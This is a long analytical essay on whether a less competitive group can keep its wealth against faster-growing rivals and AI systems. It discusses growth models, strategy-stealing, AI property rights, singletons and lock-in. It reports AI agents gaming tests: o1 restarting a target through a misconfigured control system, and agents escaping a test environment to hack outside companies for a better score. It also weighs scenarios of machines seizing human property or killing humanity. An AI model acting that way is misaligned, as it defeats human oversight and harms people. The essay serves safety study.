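A rival might outgrow the group through size alone, without being more frugal or less cautious. The researcher Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once machines can do all the work, more output can be used to build more machine workers, which produce still more output, so growth may speed up as an economy gets larger.

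Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent, while the rest of the world starts with 40 percent and grows at 4. After ten years the larger country has 69 percent of the total, and after 16 years it has 93 percent. (The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so it can describe only a limited period.)

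The same formula could favour a generous group. If the larger country gave up three percentage points of growth to support its people, its share of world output would at first fall, to about 58 percent. The advantage of size would then outweigh the lost growth, and after 22 years its share would be 73 percent. A group that starts with most of the world's output might therefore outgrow less generous rivals.

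Davidson considers several reasons why the leader might not pull away:

- **Trade.** Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks AI might lift the American share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.
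- **Dependence on imports.** No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.
- **Copying.** Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without having to make them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.
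- **Fear of the precedent.** If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their partners. People who foresaw this might prefer never to start. A single country with a strong government, or a bloc with a shared ideology, would have less to fear.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing of these objections. American AI systems would be most useful alongside factories and workers, and most of these are in other countries. An American AI might direct German workers to build robots in existing German factories, and the robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, or by a small group that had seized power. He leaves military intervention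 out of the analysis.

A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong replied that spies and leaks would matter much less once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. If so, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

A small enclave should keep trading. With 5 percent of world output, it would fall far behind if it closed its borders, but as part of a large trading bloc it could grow as fast as the bloc does, unless its partners decided to exclude it. This counts against the self-sufficiency that Brain's Australia aims for, since an enclave that produces everything at home gives up the benefits of a larger economy.

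A company could in theory do the same thing, and it has no citizens to support. Davidson imagines that one company gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI, along with $1 trillion of physical capital. If that capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. He estimated that soon after human-level AI arrives, such capital would take about a year to double, and he thought the company would probably not outgrow the world. But he later added that the company might by then have much more capable AI, which made the scenario more plausible.

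### The race for the Sun and the stars

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. If countries claimed space resources in proportion to their output, their relative positions would stay the same, but a temporary lead would become permanent. Davidson gives the example of a country that has 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. The others would catch up once technology stopped improving, unless the leader had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system.

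A small head start might also win far more than a proportional share. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum essay, considers a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines powered by the first collectors would mine asteroids to make more. The essay estimates that the collecting area would grow about eightyfold in the first four years. If one country initially invested $500 million, a country that started four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's collectors. These figures come from a simple model, and the essay's estimate that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years is admittedly subjective.

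One reader objected that a year's delay would lose so much that nobody with the technology would wait. The essay's author answered that a weaker country might still win by investing in space while stronger ones concentrated on Earth. An enclave could do this too, so the first-mover advantage would go to whoever took the race seriously first, not necessarily to the least generous competitor. That is a problem for a group of retired people, who may be slow to start.

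Beyond the solar system, generosity might put a group at a much greater disadvantage. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who settle an "oasis" such as a star system, build up resources there, and then launch "seeds", each meant to settle another oasis. The first seed to land on an empty oasis gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights at the edge of a region expanding at a large fraction of the speed of light.

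If colonists stay at an oasis for s years and their seeds then travel a distance x at speed v, they advance at an average speed of x/(s + x/v). A colony that launches N seeds, of which one in A survives, leaves N/A successors on average. The edge of the colonised region moves at the highest speed at which each colony still averages at least one successor. At that speed the average is exactly one, because colonists who expected more could have advanced faster by leaving earlier or flying farther.

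Suppose an oasis can supply 1,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survives. Colonists who use all their resources for seeds leave an average of one successor, just enough to replace themselves. Those who keep a tenth of their resources for their own comfort launch only 900 seeds and leave an average of 0.9 successors, so after 50 stops the expected number is about 0.005. They could make up the difference by staying longer at each oasis. If their resources grew by 5 percent a year, this would take about two extra years per stop, and they would keep their comforts but steadily fall behind the leaders.

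Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The few colonists who remain behind the frontier are hurrying to catch up. But his model also leaves some oases untouched in large quiet regions. An Earth full of pensioners might survive in such a region with a negligible share of the universe, though no property right would protect it.

This outcome requires colonists with varied aims who act independently for a very long time, and Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, defends this kind of assumption by looking a million years ahead, when our descendants would long since have reached hard physical limits. In two cases he can solve, colonists who want to keep up with the frontier do best to stay home until growth at home slows. If our descendants did this, the share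 of the solar system a group owned at that point would determine how many of the first ships it could launch.

### Copying the rival

A group that owns its share of machines can have them do whatever its rivals' machines do. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers this possibility for humans competing with AI systems that have different goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power usable for many purposes. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that they need not lose because they could copy any winning strategy their opponent had.

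Suppose the group owns 90 percent of the machines and its rivals own 10 percent. If the rivals build solar collectors, the group builds nine times as many. If the rivals reinvest all their output, the group reinvests nearly all of its own, keeping only a fixed amount for its members to live on. The group's share then stays close to 90 percent, and it can spend its wealth on better things after growth has slowed. This considerably weakens Bostrom's argument that a protective territory would lose because it keeps sacrificing productivity, since a patient group could postpone most of its sacrifices until then.

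The same reply works even in Hanson's race. A ship that can build an industrial base around another star must carry an enormous amount of information, and an instruction to create something worthwhile later would add almost nothing to it. If the instruction slowed the ship by one part in a million, the ship would be 5,000 light-years behind after travelling five billion, which is far less than the gap between most galaxies. The lag can't grow forever, because the universe is expanding and most of it is already out of reach. But people on Earth would have to trust machines to preserve the instruction for billions of years. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, though he is less confident about preventing changes that come from learning or growth.

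In the comments on Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai objected that the assumption is a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument and would welcome a separate name for the goal. Several things could stop the group from reaching that goal.

### When copying fails

A small group can't copy a larger rival's size. Christiano's assumption compares groups of similar size, so at best it implies that a group with 5 percent of the world's resources can keep 5 percent. If larger economies grow faster, as in Davidson's formula, the small group's share would shrink even if it copied the leader's policies perfectly, unless it could trade with the others.

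Some aims are also harder to hand over to a machine than others. A rival that only wants more machines can measure its progress by counting them, but the members want wealth that will still serve them in a century, which no simple count can measure. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would be at a disadvantage against "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake, even if AI systems did what people intended. Carlsmith considers failures of strategy-stealing, in which people with good values can't keep up by copying their rivals' strategies, a deeper threat than the waste that competition causes.

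Christiano answers that members don't need to specify everything they value at the start. They can tell an AI system to make money and to ensure that they remain in control of the company and its profits. Dai doubts that such a system can stay competitive while deferring to its owners. It loses time if it waits for them to approve a plan they can't understand, and it loses money if it obeys their mistaken orders. If it does neither, they depend on its judgement of what they would want after careful thought, which is roughly what Christiano has in mind. His scheme could then preserve the group's share while leaving the members with little direct control.

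The group's members would also need air, food and tolerable temperatures, which their rivals may not. If reactors on Earth released heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, they would warm it directly by about two thirds of a degree Celsius. That is roughly 60 times today's energy use, and an economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach it in about 14 years. The group could avoid the problem by moving its heavy industry into space, as Moravec's companies do, while its members stayed on Earth. But they would still be fragile, and the group would have to defend a whole habitable planet, a much larger target than a rival's scattered machines.

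Copying also takes time. A group that adopts each of its rival's methods a year late, but otherwise grows just as fast, ends up 74 percent as large as the rival if both grow at 30 percent a year. It ends up half as large if they double every year, and less than a four-thousandth as large if they double every month. The ratio doesn't worsen over time, so a lag is less serious than a permanent difference in growth rates. But the group could still lose almost everything if the rival used its lead to claim the Sun's energy, or if a legislature debated for a year while machines doubled monthly.

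The members may also refuse to copy a rival's tactics. A rival might threaten to wreck the planet unless others gave up their claims, and a group that cared about its own people could hardly make the same threat convincingly. Or the members may not care enough about the distant future to compete for it. Christiano argued that this could give AI systems a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

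Christiano himself suggested another way to fail, in which people could give their resources to an AI system with different goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even after engineers learn to build loyal systems, some people may not bother to use them. The group would then lose those people's wealth, just as it would through gifts to foundations that pay no human.

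## Would stronger outsiders respect the group's property?

A group that has fallen far behind its rivals can still live well if they respect its property, but its safety depends on whether they keep doing so once they could easily seize it. Optimistic accounts often assume they will. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a forum essay, argues that very competitive AI systems would make people much richer as long as property rights hold, but it doesn't explain why stronger machines would uphold those rights.

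### The fear of being next

Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that stronger outsiders would respect the group's property. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he says that short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people because they know blond people might be the next victims, and because some of their best friends are tall.

*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applies the same reasoning to people who produce nothing. Workers could agree to kill all retirees, or the idle rich, and divide up their property. But agreeing on a victim takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first successful plot would also make the next one easier, so everyone would have more to fear. Victims who live and trade among everyone else would hear of the plot early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

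On this view, property is an equilibrium, a pattern that nobody gains by abandoning while others keep to it, so it doesn't require the strong to like the weak. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has no skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who obey the law. The important condition is that robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves, because then they can't weaken humans' legal protection without weakening their own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he therefore recommends that humans and machines live intermingled, so that many alliances include both.

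AI systems cannot own property under today's law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this leaves humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side values peace at 3, a successful first strike at 4, mutual attack at 1, and suffering a strike without hitting back at 0. Whatever the other side does, each side then does better by attacking, although both prefer peace to mutual attack. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that either side would lose a long series of profitable deals by attacking. But in a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they say that AI systems' long-term interest in trade depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. A group that lives off its property may have no such advantage.

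Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, tries to do without that condition in *The case for AI property rights*. He thinks machines would respect the property of humans who did no work at all, because taking it would make everyone's property less safe. His example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, and Alaska would lose a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust American property rights afterwards.

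Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi suggests that machines could have a similar motive to protect human property. In a world with three kinds of AI system, with A the weakest and C the strongest, A owns property and still does useful work today, but B and C will eventually do that work better. If the machines agree now to take property from owners who are no longer useful, A will later lose its own savings, so it has a selfish reason to defend the humans' property.

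This works only if every machine expects successors. Suppose everyone knew that C was the best machine physically possible. C would have nobody to fear and could take what it wanted. B would expect to lose its property to C anyway, so it would gain nothing by sparing A, and A would likewise gain nothing by sparing the humans. Uncertainty about which generation is the last would prevent this.

Assadi also replies that the best machines might still need the weaker ones. Suppose humans receive 1 percent of all income and the weaker machines earn 40 percent. If the best machines took the humans' income, and the weaker ones then demanded 5 percent more pay because their savings were less safe, the extra pay would come to 2 percent of all income, twice what the seizure brought in.

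### Where the precedent might stop

People who share this view sometimes point to the Amish, a religious community in North America that avoids much modern technology and refuses to fight. Other Americans could easily take their farms but haven't. However, the Amish sell food and furniture, can vote, and are seen by their neighbours as fellow citizens.

The Cherokee were less fortunate, although by the 1820s many of them had taken up American farming methods and a similar form of government, as Thomas Jefferson's policy had encouraged. White settlers moved onto their land, and Andrew Jackson's government then forced the Cherokee out. Assadi considers this a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American treaties and fought harder. But that didn't save the Cherokee, and white Americans didn't conclude that their own farms would be next. The precedent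 applied only to a group that everyone could distinguish, as it did when guardians robbed the Osage. Machines might be able to distinguish humans just as clearly.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggests another dividing line, between those who work and those who don't. He also asks why fear of a precedent doesn't protect pigs. People who expect powerful AI could stop eating animals in the hope that machines will show humans the same restraint. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most still eat meat. Assadi replies that animals don't follow any rule against killing, whereas humans can keep a bargain. He adds that few people today expect stronger successors, but every AI system will. These differences are real, but the example still shows that intelligent agents can ignore a precedent when the victims seem different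 enough.

History gives Assadi some support, since conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. An adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax Chinese farmers instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. But idle humans among better machines would produce nothing to tax, so a conqueror would gain nothing by sparing them.

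Russia's economic collapse between 1918 and 1921 is also weaker evidence than it looks that confiscating property reduces output. After the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But the country was also in a civil war, and the government was taking property from producers. Taking property from people who produce nothing could reduce output only by making others fear for their own.

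### Seizure by vote, inflation or fraud

Machines could take what humans have without breaking the law. Bostrom warns that stronger agents could rob weaker ones by getting governments to pass laws that favour the strong. A reader of Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air because it rusts metal and feeds fires. The law would apply to everyone equally but harm only those who need to breathe. The AI systems would pay for the air of everyone alive at the time, but later generations would have to buy theirs at the market price.

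The precedent argument is weakest here, because machines that would be alarmed to see humans lose their shares have little reason to fear a law about oxygen. The same reader also mentions hyperinflation, which would wipe out old savings. That would hurt machines with savings too, and would do less harm to humans who owned shares or land. Hanson proposes enforcing retirement contracts so consistently that breaking them would endanger contracts in general. That could protect pensions, but it would keep the air breathable only if the contracts covered air.

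Fraud is another way around the precedent, because machines that can't fall for the tricks that fool humans would have no selfish reason to forbid them. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* compares humans to dogs with property rights, who would soon sign away everything they had. The reader suggests a basic income, so that no single bad bargain could ruin anyone permanently.

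Partial seizure is also easier to justify than total seizure. Jefferson's plan rested on the idea that tribes with modern farms would need much less land, perhaps a tenth as much by Assadi's estimate, and could give up the rest. Machines could make the same argument about human land. Assadi expects wars and some confiscation to continue, and argues only that total loss is unlikely. But a group that lost half its property every century would have less than a thousandth of it left after ten centuries.

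### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, argues that powerful AI systems would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so large, as some people hope. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

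Humans might offer to pay for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a result known as comparative advantage. Yudkowsky replies that gaining from trade doesn't make it better than taking the other country's land. A machine that could make more from the sunlight than humans could offer for it would do better to keep it.

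He expects at least some machines to try to get all the energy they can, because companies train AI systems to persist with hard problems. In one hacking test, the computer that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system and used it to restart the computer with a command that printed the answer. A reader replied that the developers of a program that plays the board game Hex struggled to make it finish off a game it was certain to win, because they had rewarded it only for winning. So persistence depends partly on what training rewards. But even one machine that tried to take all the energy it could might darken the Earth if the others didn't stop it.

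Yudkowsky argues only that the size of the solar system doesn't protect people from a machine that doesn't care about them. He says a machine that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Several readers of the LessWrong copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* thought that machines might care slightly about humans. One noted that Arnault has given away roughly $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of his fortune and more than a million times the fraction in question. Another proposed a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it into an empire, and the founder then asks for a pension of $77 a year. Humans would likewise be asking machines they had created to let them keep something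 they already had.

Sceptics answered that givers choose their own causes, which might not include humans. Each earlier generation of AI might also ask for an Earth of its own. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a million such gifts would use less than 0.05 percent of the Sun's energy. A better objection is that, besides leaving a gap in the collectors, the machines would have to leave the Earth's matter alone and shield the planet from the collectors' waste heat. A machine might care enough about human survival to pay $1 for it, but not the $2 it would cost. It might also care in a way that humans would hate, for example by keeping them as pets.

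A machine might spare humans out of fear. It could suspect that it was in a simulation testing how it treated its creators, or that it would one day meet alien powers who judged it by its record. Even a very small chance of such a test could justify a sacrifice of 4.5 × 10^-10 if failing meant losing everything. But the machine could just as easily imagine judges who reward the opposite behaviour. Assadi raises this objection to bargaining with beings one knows nothing about.

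### What an attacker gains and loses

Outsiders who act together gain by seizing the group's property if V > C + T + H. V is the value of the property, C the damage the outsiders suffer in the conflict, T what they lose because owners trust one another less, and H the most they would give up to avoid harming humans. In the table, which uses invented numbers, T is 1 percent of the outsiders' wealth, H is 0.1 percent, and the group can do less damage as it falls behind.

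| Group's share of all wealth | V | C | T | H | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 | No |
| 0.01% | 40 | 1 | 4,000 | 400 | No |

The group is in most danger while it still owns a large share that it can no longer defend. After that, it becomes safer as its share shrinks, because the outsiders' wealth grows much faster than the value of what they could take. If they had to risk 1 percent of their wealth to increase it by 0.01 percent, they would leave the group alone.

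A single dominant power needs no other owner's trust, so T is zero. It would then seize the property in the second row, and in the third row only H would stop it. If H were also zero, it would take 40 units at a cost of 1. This is the case Yudkowsky has in mind, and Assadi agrees that property rights would offer little protection in it. Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at perhaps 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and guesses that it would be about twice as high if they didn't. He attributes much of the 5 to 10 percent to the possibility that one AI system, or a closely coordinated society of them, suddenly outgrows everyone else.

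T could also be close to zero among many outsiders, if they all regarded humans as a special case. At 0.001 percent of their wealth, it would be only 4 in the third row, and without any concern for humans seizure would pay. So the members' safety depends less on how small their share becomes than on whether anyone else feels threatened by their loss. (Early on, outsiders might also attack to stop humans from switching them off or building a rival. That motive fades as humans become weaker.)

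Better coordination might let many AI systems act as one. Another reader of the LessWrong post argues that if AI systems produce everything while humans live on dividends, the systems need only agree on new rules that leave humans out, and doubts that such capable agents would find this hard. Assadi answers that intelligence doesn't remove the usual obstacles to a deal. Each side still has reasons to hide its strength and can't easily prove that it will keep its word, and neural networks are too opaque for their owners to solve either problem by exchanging copies. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but each would have to worry that another had hidden a back door in it.

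Assadi argues convincingly that AI systems would not all automatically act as one. The argument is less convincing as a permanent defence, because the machines would have centuries to work out how to coordinate and would need to succeed only once.

Having many outsiders also makes it more likely that at least one will try to seize human property. Filan imagines that each AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize some. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one tries is 39 percent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 percent. After the first seizure, the rest have less trust left to protect and might join in. To prevent that, they would have to punish the first offender quickly, as a coalition of states did when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

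### Humans on the winning side

A war over resources might have humans and machines on both sides. Bostrom considers a conflict between his eudaemonic agents and their more efficient rivals. When two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out. That might not happen here because these agents, unlike plants and animals, could negotiate and form alliances that include both kinds.

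Suppose two coalitions each control 49 percent of the world's military strength, and humans control the other 2 percent. Both coalitions would have reason to offer the humans something for their support. Bostrom adds that advanced agents might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. If so, the winners could never turn on their human partners.

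This is the most hopeful possibility for a group that has fallen far behind, but it depends on several conditions. A coalition with 70 percent of the strength wouldn't need the humans' 2 percent. Humans would also have to check a promise made by minds they didn't understand. Some humans would probably back the losing side, so the survivors might be only a fraction of the original group. Bostrom describes this route as costly and risky, and assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

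### Cheap defence and cheap attack

If defending takes much less strength than attacking, the group would survive for a while without anyone's goodwill. Suppose the group and a rival start out equally strong, and the group's relative strength then falls by 2 percent a year. The group is safe for about 55 years if a successful attack takes three times the defender's strength, and for about 345 years if it takes a thousand times. If the rival's relative strength instead doubles every year, those periods shrink to about 19 months and 10 years.

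When attacks take few resources, that can help or harm the group, depending on who can strike back. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argues that war usually costs more than trade, even between very unequal parties, and insurgents have often inflicted heavy losses on much stronger armies. As the machines grow richer, they have more for an insurgent to damage, though they can also spend more on protecting it. If members could still retaliate after an attack, C might stay high even when their share was tiny.

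Other readers expect a superintelligent machine to have weapons that leave no time for retaliation. It might release a virus that spreads around the world before anyone shows symptoms, or drones the size of a cell that all attack on the same signal. C would then be almost zero, and a machine with no other reason to hold back would attack for even a very small gain. The reader who had defended trade replied that the cost of killing everyone wouldn't be zero. That is true, but Yudkowsky's argument only requires the cost to be smaller than the value of the Earth's sunlight and matter.

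A group's ability to deter theft also depends on the kind of property it owns. Assadi suggests that weaker AI systems facing confiscation could destroy their own data centres and leave nothing to steal. Humans could threaten to do the same with computers and factories. Farmland and sunlight are much harder to destroy, so a group that had put its wealth into land to escape rising rents would be less able to deter an attacker this way.

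## What arrangements could make the sharing last?

A group that can neither outgrow nor deter its rivals might still get them to compete under different rules. The most ambitious proposal is Bostrom's singleton, a single authority over the whole world. Other proposals would tax capital worldwide, set binding limits on the group's own spending, ban AI systems that work for nobody, or cap AI capabilities.

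### One authority for the whole world

Bostrom considers two ways to keep joyless competitors from taking over. He rejects the first, preventing them from arising, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. The second is for a singleton, a single authority at the highest level of decision-making, to change what makes an agent successful. It would tax activities that are competitive but not worth having for their own sake, and subsidize eudaemonic agents. He prefers a tax to a ban because a tax would still let joyless agents do the jobs they are best at. Voluntary support for eudaemonic agents would probably fall short, because if a million people wanted that way of life to survive, each would leave the others to pay for it.

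The tax could be low. Suppose again that the group consumes 3 percent of its wealth each year and its rivals consume 1 percent, so the group's wealth grows two percentage points more slowly. If the singleton taxes the rivals' wealth and the group invests the proceeds, both sides' wealth grows at the same rate once the group's share of total wealth equals the tax rate divided by 2 percent.

| Yearly tax on the rivals' wealth | Share of all wealth at which the group settles |
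|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 1.8% | 90% |

The group ends up with the same share wherever it starts, because a given payment adds proportionally more to a small fortune than to a large one. If the members spent the subsidy instead of investing it, their share would keep shrinking, but their income would rise with their rivals' wealth. A modest share therefore costs little to protect, as long as somebody can make the rivals pay the subsidy.

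Bostrom says a singleton could be a world government, an alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a single superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. It might do little besides enforce a few basic laws, but it would have to stop any faction inside it, including colonists in distant star systems, from growing strong enough to overturn those laws.

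Bostrom proposes that the colonists build machines that want to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on to every machine they make, with stricter checks as technology improves. If each generation of machines had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the desire, a single line of descent would have a 63 percent chance of losing it within 1,000 generations. If stricter checks halved each generation's chance, the line's total chance of ever losing the desire would stay below 1 in 500.

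The greatest drawback of a singleton is the risk that it turns out badly. Bostrom admits that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Kuwait's government fled to Saudi Arabia and asked other states for help, but the victims of a world government would have no foreign country to flee to.

### Could a law last a million years?

Most governments don't last long enough to sustain a sharing arrangement over the long term, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could change that. Past governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or soldiers joined a rebellion. A worldwide institution staffed by loyal AI systems would face no foreign invaders and have no ageing leaders or soldiers who might change sides.

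Such an institution could store whole AI minds that understood its founders' intentions, and consult a fresh copy whenever a new kind of case came up. It could also keep many copies in different places and follow the majority. As with Moravec's companies, this would protect it against faults in individual copies but not against a flaw they all shared.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals as they learned about the world. An institution could guard against such changes by resetting its systems often or, in the extreme case, by halting technological progress and much of philosophy. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because a stagnant one could do it. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that people first learn to build loyal AI systems. If people fail at that but keep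 building more powerful systems, misaligned AI could end up ruling the world.

This means a law guaranteeing the members a decent income could outlast any constitution in history. But the same methods would also preserve a badly written law. Suppose the law reserved payments for people with no artificial parts in their brains. If everyone accepted some implant over the next few centuries, nobody would qualify. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This seems much safer than fixing every detail, but it works only if nobody can manipulate the voters.

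A group could also secure its institutions for a few decades at first, then extend the period as it learned. But before it made them permanent, someone else might establish a permanent world order that the group would have to live under. If the chance of that were 0.1 percent each year, the chance over 1,000 years would be 63 percent.

### Taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel think a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. It would offset both unequal saving and unequal returns. If the largest fortunes grow at 30 percent a year and ordinary ones at 27, an extra tax of three percentage points a year on the largest would keep the ratio between them constant.

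The tax would slow growth more than it would today. In an automated economy, reinvested output becomes machines that make more output, so saving directly determines the growth rate. If the return on capital is 30 percent and people reinvest 70 percent of their income instead of 80 because of the tax, growth falls from 24 to 21 percent a year. After 30 years, the economy would be less than half as large as it would have been without the tax.

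In a passage added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating, and a rival that reinvested everything would pay nothing until it started to consume. They also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, because people care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending. Those taxes would help keep the wealth gaps between human families from widening, but would do little about a foundation or an AI system that never dies, which may be the group's most patient rival.

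A country can't easily levy a high capital tax alone. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but reinvests all the income in the other country. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a return of 5 percent, a year and a half at 30 percent, or seven months at 100 percent. The shift is faster if the machines wear out or become obsolete quickly. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories wouldn't need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters and space.

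Large countries can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American clients, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The United States could do this because a haven's small population keeps its economy small. In an automated economy, a haven that began with 1 percent of the world's capital and grew at 60 percent a year, while everyone else grew at 30, would have as much capital as the rest of the world after about 22 years. It could then ignore other countries' sanctions or threaten them with its own.

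Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to monitor such agreements and credibly threaten countries that break them. They call this hope tenuous. It is strongest before any haven has grown large enough to resist.

Governments could instead regulate how much people save. American law already requires many foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest that a similar minimum for individuals could stop the wealth of the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else's. A maximum would keep others from using up the capital their descendants will need. If both limits were 3 percent and everyone earned the same return, nobody's share would change. The main weakness is that spending is hard to define. Trammell and Patel warn that people might count research as spending, though it is close to investment, and a rival that wanted only more machines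 could call each new factory consumption.

### Rules the group could set for itself

The members can correct their own overspending without anyone else's agreement. They could put their capital into a trust that pays out only 1 percent a year and reinvests the rest, which would match their rivals' spending rate in the running example. A group with 90 units of wealth would at first consume 0.9 units a year instead of 2.7. With a 30 percent return, its consumption would be back at 2.7 in a little over four years. With a 5 percent return, that would take 28 years, and consumption would take about 57 years to exceed what it would have been without the trust, so many of those who voted for it would never benefit.

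That is the reason to make the trust binding. Trammell and Patel expect more families to restrict their heirs in this way, and they expect AI systems to be better than people at committing to a policy. But a trust lasts only while the law upholds it. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older device for keeping estates in a family.

Unlike the strict settlements of British landowners, a good trust would limit how much its members spend but let its managers choose what it owns. The members would also need the power to dismiss bad managers, which Osage wards lacked. But if members could appoint anyone, they could choose a manager who promised larger payments. A reasonable compromise would let a simple majority replace the managers but require a much larger majority to raise the payments.

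The group would also need a rule for births. It could fix the number of shares and make parents divide their own among their children. This would protect everyone else's shares but could leave the descendants of large families with very little. Trammell and Patel's idea of subsidising small inheritances, perhaps with a "baby bonus", suggests a milder rule, under which every newborn would get a modest minimum from the common stock and parents would provide the rest.

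A rule that limits new members should also make existing membership very hard to revoke. If members fear losing their place, as many Kuwaitis lost theirs, they have less reason to support a long-term plan whose benefits they might never receive.

All these rules deal with losses that the members bring on themselves. They don't stop founders, foundations or machines outside the group from capturing new wealth.

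### Banning machines that work for nobody

One proposed rule would prevent any population of AI systems from copying itself, trading and supporting itself financially without acting for a human. People could still use AI systems to run factories or manage investments, as long as the systems stayed under human direction. The rule is meant to stop machines from keeping part of the economy's output for themselves. It might require little sacrifice at first, because few companies want to build a system that keeps its own earnings.

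There is already some evidence of this danger. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those agents weren't financing themselves, but the episode shows that developers can't always contain their agents.

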